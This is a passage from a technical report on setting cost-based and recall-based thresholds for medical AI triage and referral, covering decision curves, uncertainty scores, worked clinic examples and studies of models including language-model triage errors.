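Overdiagnosis is a further objection. Some cancers would never have caused symptoms, so missing one does no harm and may spare the patient an operation. If 40% of melanomas were harmless, the average cost of a miss would fall from 100 to 60, and the lower threshold would rise from 0.010 to 0.017. This adjustment assumes that the same share of melanomas is harmless at every score. If the model tends to give harmless melanomas low scores, a miss at a low score costs less than average, and a single value of C_FN cannot represent misses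 at every score.

These objections are reasons to doubt any single figure, but a clinic that leaves costs out still makes an assumption about them. With a uniform threshold of 0.90, it sends home patients with a 9% chance of melanoma, which makes sense only if a missed melanoma is no worse than about 11 reviews. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* makes the related point that a model's prediction of a 40% risk of prostate cancer can't help anyone decide on a biopsy unless they know whether 40% is high or low.

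A better response is to report results for a range of costs. Vickers and Elkin (2006), in *Decision curve analysis*, developed a way to do this that needs only the data used to test the model. For each threshold probability *t*, they calculate

net benefit = *TP*/*n* − (*FP*/*n*) × *t*/(1 − *t*),

where *TP* and *FP* are the numbers of true and false positives among *n* patients. The formula subtracts each false positive as a fraction of a true one, and the fraction comes from the threshold. Plotting net benefit against the threshold gives the decision curve.

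In the invented clinic, the important decision is whether to clear a lesion or have a human see it, so a "positive" is any lesion that the system refers or flags. The table gives the net benefit per 10,000 lesions, measured in melanomas. A threshold of 0.005 means that finding one melanoma is worth 200 reviews, and at a threshold of 0.05 it is worth 20.

| Threshold | Clear only lesions below the threshold | Refer every lesion | Uniform threshold of 0.90 |
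|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 222 | 201 | 139 |
| 0.01 | 208 | 152 | 138 |
| 0.05 | 154 | −263 | 132 |

This table shows that the 0.90 rule is a poor choice, even to people who disagree by a factor of ten about the cost of missing a melanoma. They may even agree on what to do with every lesion, because the system takes the same actions whenever a miss costs between 50 and 500 reviews. No lesion in the clinic has a probability between 0.002 and 0.02, the range where those costs would lead to different actions. A real model produces many more distinct scores, so changing the cost would usually change the action for some lesions.

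*A Parsimonious Machine Learning Model for Predicting Invasive Coronary Angiography Referral* reports the consequences of using a heart-disease model per 1,000 patients at thresholds of 5%, 10%, 15%, 20% and 30%. A hospital still has to choose one threshold before it uses a model, but it can see the consequences of each option. If it cannot agree on the costs of errors, it can set a target for recall instead.

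### More than two diagnoses

When there are several possible diagnoses, the clinic needs a cost for every combination of action and true diagnosis. Suppose it adds basal cell carcinoma, a skin cancer that rarely spreads, and sets the cost of missing one at a tenth of the cost of missing a melanoma.

| Action | Benign | Basal cell carcinoma | Melanoma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0 | 10 | 100 |
| Refer | 1 | 1 | 1 |
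| Flag | 4 | 0 | 0 |

The system calculates each action's expected cost by multiplying each entry in the action's row by the probability of the corresponding diagnosis and adding the results. It then takes the action with the lowest expected cost. If a lesion has a 92% probability of being benign and an 8% probability of being a basal cell carcinoma, clearing has an expected cost of 0.8 and referral has an expected cost of 1, so the system clears it. If the 8% is for melanoma instead, the expected cost is 8 for clearing, 3.68 for flagging and still 1 for referral, so the system refers it.

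A better cut-off was enough in the two-class example, but it is not enough here. Clearing lesion A from the earlier example, which is almost certainly one of two harmless growths, has an expected cost of 0.5. Clearing lesion B, which has an 8% chance of being melanoma, has an expected cost of 8. Yet B has the higher top-class probability, so any uniform threshold on that probability that clears A also clears B.

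Dermatologists have produced a table of this kind for seven types of lesion. *A reinforcement learning model for AI-based decision support in skin cancer* used the dermatologists' rewards and penalties to train a network, so the value of a correct or incorrect diagnosis depended on the type of lesion. On 1,511 test images, the network correctly classified 79.5% of the 171 melanomas (95% confidence interval 73.5% to 85.6%), significantly more than a network trained without the rewards. Most of the improvement came from melanomas that the other network had misclassified as naevi. The paper used the table in training, but a clinic could use a similar one to choose between clearing, referring and flagging.

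### A fixed number of reviews

A clinic may not have enough dermatologists to do all the reviews that its costs justify. Pietraszek handles this case by limiting the share of cases referred to the number the experts can process divided by the number that arrive. He proposed the limit partly because the cost of referral can be hard to estimate and strongly affects how many cases a system refers.

Suppose the clinic's dermatologists can review only 300 of the 10,000 lesions. Without a review, the system would clear or flag each lesion, whichever has the lower expected cost. A perfect review avoids that cost, which is the smaller of *p* × C_FN and (1 − *p*) × C_FP. From the lowest-risk group to the highest, the savings per lesion are 0.2, 2, 3.68, 2.8 and 0.8, so all 300 reviews should go to the third group, where the melanoma probability is 0.08. The uniform threshold of 0.90 also refers 300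 lesions, but they come from the groups at 0.30 and 0.80.

The system then clears the 9,000 lesions at 0.002 and 0.02 and flags the remaining 700. The total cost is 7,812, compared with 11,300 under the uniform rule, and the number of cleared melanomas falls from 110 to 54. Most of the saving comes from no longer clearing any lesions at 0.08. If the clinic kept the uniform rule's 300 referrals and flagged all 700 of these lesions, the cost would fall to 8,276.

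As fewer reviews become available, the referral band narrows toward a probability of 3.8%, where clearing and flagging have the same expected cost. Under a uniform rule, it narrows toward 50%. The cost-based plan leads to 528 needless biopsies, so a clinic that is also short of biopsy appointments would need a higher C_FP or a separate limit on flags.

### Scores from balanced training data

The thresholds apply to real probabilities, but a model's raw scores may be far from them. Developers often train on equal numbers of melanomas and benign lesions so that the model gets enough examples of melanoma. Its scores then reflect a melanoma share of 50%, which makes them too high for a clinic where the true share is 2.5%.

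The correction is easiest in odds, the probability of disease divided by the probability of no disease:

odds in the clinic = odds from the model × (prevalence odds in the clinic / prevalence odds in training).

A score of 0.20 means odds of 0.20/0.80, or 0.25. The prevalence odds are 1 in training and 0.025/0.975, or 0.0256, in the clinic. The corrected odds are therefore 0.25 × 0.0256 = 0.0064, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.006. This is below the lower threshold of 0.01, so the system should clear the lesion, even though the raw score implies a 20% chance of melanoma.

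The developer can convert the thresholds instead of the scores. In this clinic, 0.01 and 0.75 correspond to raw scores of about 0.28 and 0.99. If the developer forgot the correction and flagged every lesion with a raw score above 0.75, the clinic would send patients with a chance of melanoma as low as 7% straight to urgent appointments. If a model is trained where the disease is rarer than in the clinic, its raw scores are too low, and the system clears patients it should refer.

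The correction assumes that the scores were right for the training mix and that only the proportions differ. It does not help if the clinic's melanomas look different from those in the training set, for instance because patients come in at an earlier stage of the disease. Net benefit, like selective risk, needs reweighting when the disease is overrepresented in the test set. *Weighted metrics are required when evaluating the performance of prediction models* explains this for studies that include only a sample of the patients without the disease.

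### Thresholds found by search

Developers can also skip the formula and try many pairs of thresholds on labelled cases. Gandouz, Holzmann and Heider did this in an early medical example, *Machine learning with asymmetric abstention for biomedical decision-making* (2021). They fitted simple models to three datasets, on breast cancer, prostate cancer and fetal heart recordings, and compared referral bands centred on 0.5 with bands that could be centred elsewhere. For each type, they multiplied the share of cases that the model decided by the Matthews correlation coefficient, and chose the band with the highest product. The coefficient measures agreement between predictions and true classes, and equals 1 when every prediction is right.

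On the breast cancer data, the best symmetric band was 0.37 to 0.63 and the best asymmetric one was 0.263 to 0.463. The asymmetric band raised the coefficient from 0.951 to 0.98, but it also raised referrals from 2.6% to 4.3% of cases. On the prostate data, it reduced referrals from 12.6% to 7%, and the coefficient fell from 0.556 to 0.54. The advantage disappeared when Gandouz and colleagues balanced the classes. They also selected the bands on the test data, so the results are probably too favourable.

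Costs play no part in this search. The Matthews coefficient stays the same when the two classes are swapped, so it cannot account for which one is dangerous. If the breast cancer scores were calibrated, the asymmetric band would allow software to clear a patient with a 26% chance of malignancy. The formula justifies this only if a missed cancer costs less than four times as much as a review.

Prat, Mahmud and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal large language models for bladder tumor detection in cystoscopy*, used costs to choose their thresholds. They asked general-purpose models from OpenAI to estimate the probability of malignancy in images of the inside of the bladder. They set the cost of a missed malignancy at 2, a false alarm at 1 and an abstention at 0.15. They then tried pairs of thresholds in steps of 0.01 on 287 images and kept the pair with the lowest total cost. For GPT-5 with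 their most detailed prompt, an image was called benign at a probability of 0.05 or below and malignant at 0.85 or above, with abstention in between.

The formula gives 0.15/2 = 0.075 for the lower threshold and 1 − 0.15/1 = 0.85 for the upper one. The search produced the same upper threshold but a stricter lower one, 0.05. GPT-5 may have underestimated the risk in images it scored between 0.05 and 0.075. The difference may also be due to chance. If few or none of the 287 images had scores in that range, there was almost no data to distinguish the two values.

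With these thresholds, GPT-5 classified 889 of the 1,433 images (62%) itself. Its sensitivity on those images was 99.1%, compared with 82.5% when it had to classify every image. The reported rates imply about six missed malignancies and 11 false alarms among the 889. The 1,433 images seem to include the 287 used to choose the thresholds. They came from only 23 patients, all having surgery for suspected tumours, and nearly two thirds of the images were malignant. Because the search fitted the thresholds to this mix of cases, they may not suit routine follow-up, where tumours are less common.

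Prat and colleagues used the models' raw probabilities. Their measure of calibration, the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy, was 9.2 percentage points for GPT-5, which is larger than either version of the lower threshold (0.05 or 0.075). That average covers all scores and does not show the error near 0.05, where the system decides whether to clear an image, so the study's results cannot establish that the formula's 0.075 would have been safe for GPT-5.

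The average also counts overestimates and underestimates equally, although an underestimate is more likely to result in a sick patient being sent home. *Cost-Aware Calibration of Classifiers* (Yang and Bi, 2025) gives an example with 100 patients in five risk groups, where the model underestimates the risk in only one group, which has ten patients. That group accounts for 22% of the ordinary calibration error, but 59% when underestimates count five times as much.

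Accurate low probabilities matter more when a miss is considered worse. Prat and colleagues treated a missed malignancy as only about 13 times as bad as a review. If they had used the invented clinic's ratio of 100, the lower threshold would have been 1%, and GPT-5 would have had to reliably distinguish a 0.5% risk from a 2% risk.

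## Choosing the score that decides referral

The cost-based thresholds depend on accurate probabilities of melanoma, which a model may not provide. Some developers instead refer the cases where the model's predictions are most uncertain overall, or most uncertain about melanoma in particular. These scores can select very different patients for review, even when the number of reviews is the same.

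### Probability and expected cost

The simplest score is the predicted probability of the dangerous class, because it needs only one run of the network. If several diagnoses are dangerous, the developer can add their probabilities. If the clinic clears every lesion below a lower threshold of 1%, the score must be calibrated near that threshold. Calibration matters less if the clinic reviews the 300 riskiest lesions, since a model that doubles every low probability still ranks those lesions in the same order.

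Expected cost needs a calibrated probability for every class and a table of costs. With one dangerous class, the expected cost of clearing a lesion is its melanoma probability times a constant, so expected cost ranks lesions the same way as the total probability of dangerous classes. The two scores can rank lesions differently when some misses are worse than others. Using the costs from the earlier table, a lesion with a 20% chance of basal cell carcinoma has an expected cost of 2, and one with a 5% chance of melanoma has an expected cost of 5. Expected cost ranks the second lesion higher, even though its total probability of dangerous classes is lower. The expected-cost rule also assumes a perfect reviewer. Learned referral avoids this assumption by modeling the reviewer too.

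With only two classes, entropy and melanoma probability rank lesions in the same order as long as the melanoma probability is below 50%, so the choice of score matters little. With three classes, it can matter a lot. Suppose 1,000 lesions resemble lesion A, which is probably one of two harmless growths and has a 0.5% chance of being melanoma. Another 1,000 resemble lesion B, which has a 90% chance of being a naevus and an 8% chance of being melanoma. The dermatologists can review 1,000. Ranking by entropy sends them the first group and leaves 80 melanomas unreviewed in the second, whereas ranking by melanoma probability sends them the second group and leaves five unreviewed in the first. Entropy still has the lower selective risk, 10% compared with 50%, because selective risk also counts every confusion between the two harmless growths as an error.

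The model's probabilities are a poor basis for deciding referral when a lesion looks unlike anything in the training data, or when the patient has a cancer that is not among the model's classes. The model may then give melanoma a low probability for no good reason. Disagreement between several networks is sometimes a sign of this problem.

### What disagreement adds

Mutual information measures how much several networks, or several runs of one network, disagree about a case. It is the entropy of their average prediction minus the average entropy of their separate predictions.

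Suppose ten networks all give a lesion an 8% chance of melanoma. The entropy of their average prediction and the average entropy of their separate predictions are both 0.402 bits, so the mutual information, which is the difference between the two, is zero. For another lesion, five networks give 1% and five give 15%. The average prediction is still 8%, with an entropy of 0.402 bits, but the separate predictions have an average entropy of 0.345 bits, so the mutual information is 0.057 bits.

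A system that ranks by mutual information would refer the second lesion before the first, although the networks' average probability of melanoma is 8% for both. If that average is calibrated, clearing either lesion has the same expected cost, and the clinic should refer both. Disagreement is useful only if the average tends to be wrong where the networks disagree. A developer can check this by comparing how often the disease occurs when the networks agree and when they disagree, among labelled cases with similar average probabilities. If the frequencies match, disagreement adds no information about the disease beyond the average probability.

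Mutual information also has the same limitation as entropy, because it does not depend on which class the networks disagree about.

### Splitting mutual information by class

In *Not Just How Much, But Where*, Toure and Stephens split mutual information into one term per class, so that a system can refer cases based only on its uncertainty about the dangerous class.

1. Run the network several times on the same image. For each class *k*, calculate the mean probability *μ*ₖ and the variance *σ*ₖ² across the runs.
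2. Write the entropy as a sum with one term, −*p* log *p*, for each class. The second derivative of this term is −1/*p*, so the curve bends most sharply at low probabilities.
3. Approximate the entropy of each run with a second-order Taylor expansion around the mean prediction, then average over the runs. The first-order terms cancel, because deviations from a mean add up to zero. The average entropy is therefore roughly the entropy of the mean prediction minus the sum of *σ*ₖ²/(2*μ*ₖ).
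4. Subtract this average from the entropy of the mean prediction. The result is

mutual information ≈ Σ *σ*ₖ²/(2*μ*ₖ).

Each class contributes its variance divided by twice its mean probability. The formula uses natural logarithms, so the result is in nats (1 nat is about 1.44 bits).

The variance of the melanoma probability would be a simpler score, but it shrinks when the class is rare. Because a probability lies between 0 and 1, its variance cannot exceed *μ*(1 − *μ*), where *μ* is its mean. This limit is 0.0099 for a class with a mean of 0.01 and 0.25 for a class with a mean of 0.5. Dividing the variance by twice the mean changes these limits to 0.495 and 0.25, so a rare class can score as high as a common one.

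The table shows the effect on smaller disagreements, where half of the runs give one probability and half give the other.

| Probabilities from the runs | Mean | Variance | Variance ÷ (2 × mean) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% and 1.9% | 0.01 | 0.000081 | 0.00405 |
| 49.1% and 50.9% | 0.50 | 0.000081 | 0.000081 |

Both rows have the same variance. But in the first row, the runs' risk estimates differ 19-fold and fall on opposite sides of the invented clinic's lower threshold of 0.01. The disagreement in the second row is trivial. After the division, the first row's score is 50 times the second's.

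The approximation can fail for rare classes. If one run in 100 gives melanoma a probability of 100% and the other 99 give it zero, the formula yields 0.495 nats, but melanoma's exact share of the mutual information is 0.046 nats. Toure and Stephens detect such cases by comparing the first term they omit from the expansion with the term they use. They treat a ratio above 0.3 as a sign that the score is unreliable, and describe this threshold as a practical tolerance that depends on the task.

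Even when the approximation is accurate, the melanoma term is zero if every run gives melanoma an 8% chance. The term measures the model's uncertainty about the risk, which can be low even when the risk is high.

A score based on one class can also miss unfamiliar patients. Toure and Stephens trained networks to predict death among adults in intensive care, then gave them data from newborns. When the score included only the uncertainty term for death, a random newborn scored higher than a random adult 74% of the time. Adding the term for survival raised this to 81.5%. A system meant to catch unfamiliar patients should therefore use the uncertainty from all classes.

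### The retinopathy experiment

Toure and Stephens tested ten referral policies on diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can cause blindness. They pooled 39,970 photographs of the back of the eye from three public collections and sorted them into four grades. The two higher grades were critical, meaning the patient needed treatment. The test set had 7,948 photographs, 1,777 of them critical.

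The main model was a Bayesian neural network, which learns a distribution for each weight instead of a single value. For each photograph, the researchers drew 30 sets of weights and recorded the prediction from each. Each policy referred the 20% of photographs with the highest scores. The best class-specific policy calculated the new term for both critical grades and used the larger value as its score.

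The paper reports the retained miss rate, where a miss is a critical photograph graded as safe. Multiplying this rate by the share of critical photographs the network kept gives the cleared-miss rate.

| Score | Retained miss rate | Critical photographs referred | Cleared-miss rate | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-class probability | 43.9% | — | — | 15.4% |
| Entropy | 40.1% | 748 | 23.2% | 15.8% |
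| Mutual information | 33.9% | 594 | 22.6% | 16.2% |
| Best class-specific score | 30.2% | 484 | 22.0% | 17.3% |

Selective risk, which counts every wrong grade, ranks the ten scores in the opposite order to the retained miss rate. A developer who chose the score with the lowest selective risk would pick top-class probability, which has the highest retained miss rate.

The policy that added the raw variances of the two critical grades also did badly, with a retained miss rate of 40.9%, slightly worse than entropy's. The most severe grade had a mean probability of about 0.06, low enough for the limit on variance to matter.

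The advantage of the class-specific score nearly disappears in the cleared-miss rate. The class-specific score left about 390 critical photographs graded as safe and unreviewed, compared with about 401 for mutual information and 413 for entropy. These differences are small enough to be due to chance. Much of the gap in the retained miss rate comes from its denominator, the number of critical photographs that were not referred. Entropy referred 264 more critical photographs than the class-specific score, but the network would have graded most of them as critical without review. Toure and Stephens count it as an advantage that their score refers fewer critical cases and that the network is more accurate on those it keeps. Referring fewer critical cases leaves more reviews for other photographs but prevents few additional misses.

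Without referral, the network would have missed 655 critical photographs. With the class-specific score, reviewers could catch 265 of these in about 1,590 reviews, twice as many as they could with random referral. The network still missed three in ten of the critical photographs it kept, so system recall could not exceed 78% even with perfect reviewers. Besides using a better score, a clinic has to set the threshold to reach the recall it needs. If this produces too many referrals, the clinic needs a better network.

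None of the ten policies ranked photographs by the probability of a critical grade or by expected cost, so the experiment cannot show whether ranking by uncertainty about the dangerous class works better than either. A footnote describes another simple alternative, which merges the grades into safe and critical before calculating mutual information. Its retained miss rate, averaged over all coverages, was 0.284, compared with 0.285 for the best class-specific score. Toure and Stephens left it out of the main comparison because it was not part of their method and sometimes failed numerically.

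### A different network, a different winner

The ranking changed when Toure and Stephens instead estimated uncertainty with Monte Carlo dropout and with an ensemble of five networks. The table gives the retained miss rate at 80% coverage. It includes another score from the paper, safe–critical confusion, which is high when probability shifts between a safe grade and a critical one from run to run.

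| Score | Bayesian network | Monte Carlo dropout | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-class probability | 43.9% | 34.0% | — |
| Entropy | 40.1% | 29.4% | — |
| Mutual information | 33.9% | 45.9% | — |
| Best class-specific score from the first test | 30.2% | 39.0% | 31.4% |
| Safe–critical confusion | 33.5% | 31.6% | 23.7% |

Under dropout, plain entropy had the lowest miss rate, and the class-specific score that had done best in the first test did worse than top-class probability. The columns come from different networks, so only comparisons within a column are fair.

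Toure and Stephens attribute the reversal to the Taylor approximation. For photographs of the most severe grade, the approximation passed their reliability check 63% of the time with the Bayesian network but only 22% of the time with dropout. This cannot be the whole explanation, because the approximation passed 85% of the time with the ensemble, and the class-specific score still did worse than safe–critical confusion. Averaged over all coverages, the class-specific score also did worse than ordinary mutual information with the ensemble. A developer who adopts a score from a published comparison therefore has to test it again on the network the clinic will use.

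### Language models

A language model can abstain in words or state how confident it is, but neither necessarily reflects the danger to the patient. Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Abstain*, tested this with multiple-choice medical questions. They had GPT-4.1-mini remove the most important clue from each question and added an option to abstain. Annotators judged that a clinician would defer or ask for more information on 38 of 49 altered questions, but the Qwen model tested abstained on only five of those 38.

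The instructions told models that one option was correct and asked for their best effort, which may have discouraged abstention. The models also date from 2024 and 2025. Because the benchmark does not weigh wrong answers by the harm they would do, a model could score well and still guess in the most dangerous cases.

In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) at Mount Sinai in New York tested triage advice from ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's consumer health service. ChatGPT Health had to choose one of four levels of urgency, from staying at home to going to the emergency department. The experiment did not test an abstention threshold.

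In 33 of 64 responses to emergencies (52%), it recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours instead of emergency care. All 64 responses came from variations on two scenarios, an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis, and asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. It made no such errors in 128 other responses to four textbook emergencies, such as stroke, so the 52% is not an estimate for emergencies in general. But the asthma answers show why an explanation is a poor referral score. In one response, it identified a raised carbon dioxide level as an early sign of poor breathing, but gave this little weight because the findings did not prove immediate respiratory failure.

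In *Evaluation format, not model capability, drives triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera (2026) attribute triage failure to the exam-style format, which forced a single choice and suppressed clarifying questions. They compared this format with patient-style messages on five other models, so their experiment does not directly retest ChatGPT Health.

Newer models also make this kind of error. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* reports that ChatGPT-5.5 recommended too little urgency in 4 of 50 responses to high-risk respiratory questions, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 8 and Grok 4.1 in 11. All three models made this error at a higher rate on these questions than across all 150 responses.

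### Comparing scores at equal workload

A developer can choose between scores with the following procedure.

1. Collect labelled cases that the network did not see in training, and calculate every candidate score for each one. Include the probability of the dangerous class and, if the clinic has agreed on costs, the expected cost.
2. Decide how many reviews the clinic can do, such as 10% of cases, and let each score choose that many. Keep the number of flagged cases equal as well. Otherwise, a score could appear safer just because the system sends more patients straight to urgent appointments.
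3. Compare the cleared-miss rates. Repeat this at slightly higher and lower workloads, because the best score can change with coverage.
4. Repeat the comparison with at least two ways of estimating uncertainty, such as an ensemble and Monte Carlo dropout. Choose the network and the score together.
5. Confirm the result on new cases, since the winner of a comparison among many scores probably owes part of its lead to luck.

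Two scores usually clear many of the same patients, so the comparison depends on the patients whom one clears and the other refers. Suppose the first score alone clears 15 melanomas and the second alone clears five. If the scores were equally good, a split at least this uneven would happen about 4% of the time. If the split is closer to even, the developer has little reason to prefer a score that needs 30 runs per image over a probability that needs one.

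## Setting a recall target for the dangerous class

A score ranks lesions, but the clinic still has to decide how far down the list its dermatologists should read. It can use the cost rule if everyone agrees how many reviews a missed melanoma is worth. If they don't agree, the clinic can instead set a minimum recall, for example by requiring that the software clear at most 5% of melanomas, and then look for the thresholds that achieve it.

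A clinic can check from patients' records whether it meets a recall target, but nobody can observe the cost of a miss. The target also works with badly calibrated scores, because the developer only has to find the score that 95% of known melanomas exceed. Every target implies a cost for a miss, so the disagreement about costs remains, but a committee may find it easier to agree on the share of melanomas to catch than on the cost of missing one.

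### What the target has to specify

"95% sensitivity for skin cancer" could mean several different standards. A complete target for the invented clinic might read as follows.

> The software clears fewer than 5% of all patients with invasive melanoma confirmed by biopsy within 12 months of the photograph. The whole 95% confidence interval for this share must lie below 5%.

The phrase "among all patients with invasive melanoma" specifies the target's denominator. *Performance of a simplified HEART score and HEART-GP score* followed patients who saw a GP with chest pain. Within six weeks, 32 of them had a major adverse cardiac event, such as a heart attack. The GPs had urgently referred 26 of the 32, a recall of 81%. They had not referred the other six, who made up 1.2% of all the patients not referred. A service that required "a miss rate below 2%" without naming the denominator could accept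 this performance, although the GPs missed nearly one event in five.

A recall target also needs a definition of the disease. In *Comparison of usual care and the HEART score*, doctors sent home 926 patients with chest pain, and 2.2% of them had a cardiac event. If only deaths, heart attacks and emergency procedures to reopen an artery are counted, the figure falls to 0.5%. For melanoma, the equivalent choice is whether to count tumours that are still confined to the top layer of the skin.

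An advisory panel to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recommended biopsy results as the reference diagnosis for skin-lesion software, according to the Federal Register's *General and Plastic Surgery Devices; Reclassification of Optical Diagnostic Devices* (2026). Some panel members would accept expert consensus for certain benign lesions. A clinic does not normally biopsy the lesions its software clears, so it has to wait and see which patients return with a melanoma. If it stops counting too soon, it misses slow-growing tumours, but if it counts for years, it includes tumours that developed after the photograph.

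The confidence requirement matters because missed cases are few. *Computerized Self-Reported Medical History Taking to Support Early Rule Out* tested several chest-pain scores. One score classified 416 patients as low-risk, and four of them (0.96%) had a cardiac event. That rate is just under the commonly accepted limit of 1%, but its 95% confidence interval extends to about 2.4%.

### Current practice as the minimum

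The least controversial target is for patients to do no worse than they do now. Clinicians' present recall may be lower than patients expect. Bernstein, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation*, examined 864 screening mammograms from women who were diagnosed with breast cancer within the following year. Radiologists had called the woman back for further tests in 716 cases, or 83%.

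Even that level of recall is hard to match with software that clears mammograms. Fan, Thompson and colleagues (2023) explain in *Use of Expected Utility (EU) to Evaluate Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Rule-Out Devices* that researchers usually test such software on old mammograms and assume that radiologists would have read the remaining ones exactly as before. Under that assumption, removing mammograms can lower recall but cannot raise it. A target based on current practice therefore needs a margin, which is the loss of recall that the service will tolerate.

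People who weigh errors differently will disagree about how large a drop in recall to accept. In Norwegian data that Fan and colleagues reanalysed, radiologists found 61 cancers per 10,000 examinations. They would have found 60 if software had removed the 30% of examinations with the lowest scores, and 53 if it had removed 70%.

Fan and colleagues, most of whom work at the FDA, also inferred a cost from current practice. They assumed that experienced radiologists make the best possible trade-off between missed cancers and false alarms. Under that assumption, an analysis of data from a large US study implies that finding a cancer is worth 162 times as much as avoiding a false alarm. They then applied this ratio to software that would have removed 19.3% of mammograms at a US hospital. Sensitivity would have fallen from 90.6% to 90.1%, and specificity would have risen from 93.5% to 94.2%. At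 these rates, the hospital would have avoided about 200 false alarms for each cancer lost, which is better than the break-even ratio of 162. But the drop in sensitivity amounts to about one cancer, and Fan and colleagues could not conclude that the software improved screening.

The ratio is only as reliable as the assumption used to derive it. European radiologists recall fewer women than American radiologists do, so Fan and colleagues did not apply the figure of 162 to the Norwegian data.

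### Miss rates that clinicians say they accept

Emergency physicians have studied what miss rate is acceptable for years, because a few of the patients they send home with chest pain later have a heart attack. Samuels, Cocchiarale and colleagues (2022), in *What is the acceptable miss rate for a major adverse cardiac event*, asked 126 clinicians at an online conference what 30-day risk of a cardiac event they would be comfortable with when discharging a patient. Half chose 0.01% or 0.1%. Only 31% were comfortable with 1% to 2%, the rate the American College of Emergency Physicians had recommended in 2018.

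A target based on such answers has the support of the people who must work with it. But the respondents were a small, self-selected group from a conference with 2,187 attendees, and Samuels and colleagues acknowledge that the word "missed" may have made them think of lawsuits. The respondents also did not have to say how many extra patients they would admit to reach 0.01%, so they could give a strict answer without weighing the extra admissions.

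The rate of missed diagnoses that doctors say they would accept can be far below the rate they achieve. According to *The conundrum of acute chest pain in general practice*, Dutch GPs want to miss no more than 0.1% to 1.0% of acute coronary syndromes (heart attacks and unstable angina), but a Dutch study of 298 patients found that 8.2% were missed. A limit is easier to defend if it takes into account the harm of further testing. *An international, stepped wedge, cluster-randomized trial investigating the 0/1-h algorithm* cites an analysis that did this and arrived at 2%.

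The conference survey's limits apply to the patients sent home, so they limit residual prevalence and do not translate directly into recall. If the invented clinic used the 2% limit, it could keep its uniform threshold of 0.90, which clears 44% of melanomas but has a residual prevalence of only 1.13%. With a limit of 0.1%, the clinic would have to review or flag every lesion, because even the lowest-risk group has a melanoma probability of 0.2%.

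### Legal requirements and study endpoints

Since April 2026, US law has required some skin-lesion software to have a sensitivity above 90% for "lesions with high metastatic potential", or to meet an alternative that the manufacturer can justify clinically. The FDA set this requirement as one of the special controls, or binding conditions, when it moved these devices from its highest risk class to the middle one. It added the 90% figure after hearing from its advisory panel. Manufacturers must also test across ages, body sites and skin types, so that good results in one group aren't taken as evidence for all of them.

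The rule covers devices that give a second opinion to physicians trained in diagnosing skin cancer. It does not authorise software to clear patients by itself, and the panel advised that devices working alone should meet a higher standard. Most panel members also thought too little was known about real-world performance to set any special controls. The FDA disagreed, partly because a physician still makes the decision.

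Other published figures have no legal force. RSNA's *Semiautonomous Deep Learning Breast Cancer Rule-out System for Screening Mammography* describes a system whose developers chose a threshold to reach 99% sensitivity for cancers found within 12 months, and tried 97% as an alternative. Dermatology Times' *FDA Clears DermaSensor Device for Skin Cancer Detection* reports that DermaSensor, a device that helps GPs assess lesions, correctly classified 94% of 338 high-risk lesions.

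| Figure | What it measures | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Above 90%, or a justified alternative | Sensitivity for skin lesions with high metastatic potential | US legal requirement for second-opinion devices |
| 99% or 97% | Sensitivity for breast cancer within 12 months | Target chosen by a study's developers |
| 94% | DermaSensor's sensitivity for high-risk skin lesions | Study result |
| 1% to 2% | Cardiac events within 30 days among discharged patients | Professional guideline |
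| 1.5 percentage points | Tolerated increase in cardiac events in the chest-pain trial | Study endpoint |

A legal minimum may be too low for a particular clinic. With 250 melanomas, the invented clinic's software could clear 24 of them and still have a recall of just over 90%.

### What a higher target costs

The next table shows what happens in the invented clinic as the software clears fewer groups of lesions. Recall here is the share of melanomas that the software does not clear, which equals system recall if the dermatologists recognise every melanoma they see. The last column compares each row with the one above.

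| Melanoma probability of the cleared lesions | Lesions cleared | Melanomas cleared | Recall | Extra reviews per extra melanoma found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.002, 0.02 and 0.08 | 9,700 | 110 | 56.0% | – |
| 0.002 and 0.02 | 9,000 | 54 | 78.4% | 12.5 |
| 0.002 | 7,000 | 14 | 94.4% | 50 |
| 0.002, but only half of the group | 3,500 | 7 | 97.2% | 500 |

Raising recall from 94.4% to 97.2% means referring 3,500 more lesions to find seven more melanomas. That is 500 reviews for each extra melanoma, so the higher target is worthwhile only if a missed melanoma costs at least as much as 500 reviews. At £30 a review, this comes to £15,000, five times the £3,000 the clinic estimated for a miss.

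The cost rule can be used in reverse to find how bad a miss must be to justify the target. If the least suspicious lesions referred have a melanoma probability of *p*, a miss must be at least as bad as 1/*p* reviews.

The same recall target can also require more reviews per melanoma in some clinics than in others. In the second clinic described earlier, with as many melanomas but twice as many benign lesions, raising recall from 94.4% to 97.2% would take about 1,000 reviews per melanoma. A national target that is worthwhile in a specialist clinic can therefore require too many reviews to be worthwhile in general practice.

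Cost-effectiveness analysis starts with the available resources and derives the target from them. Brentnall, Atakpa and Hill (2023), in *An optimization framework to guide choice of thresholds for risk-based cancer screening*, used linear programming to divide women into risk groups with different screening intervals, minimising the expected number of advanced cancers within fixed resources. The number of advanced cancers is closer to what matters to patients than the number of misses, because a small missed cancer may do little harm if the next examination catches it. But to use this outcome, a clinic needs to know how often missed cancers become advanced, and a photograph archive does not contain that information.

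### Limiting referrals when costs are unknown

*Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (Guan, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) describes a method, BA2, for choosing both thresholds without costs or a recall target. It uses a separate cap on the share of each class that the system may refer. BA2 starts with thresholds so far apart that the system refers nearly every case, then brings them together in small steps. It raises the lower threshold if the system refers too many healthy cases, and reduces the upper threshold if the system refers too many diseased ones. It stops when the system meets both caps.

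Guan and colleagues compared BA2 with Pietraszek's method, which caps only the total number of referrals. One test used 4,177 shellfish records, 335 of them in the rarer class. With a 30% cap and equal error costs, Pietraszek's method referred 73% of the rarer class and recognised only 26% of the rest of that class. BA2 referred 28% of the class and recognised 83% of the rest.

The gap is much smaller when the referred cases stay in the denominator. Pietraszek's method wrongly assigned about 20% of the whole rare class to the common one, and BA2 about 12%. Guan and colleagues treat the 73% as a loss of control, but if the rare class were melanoma, a dermatologist would see the referred patients.

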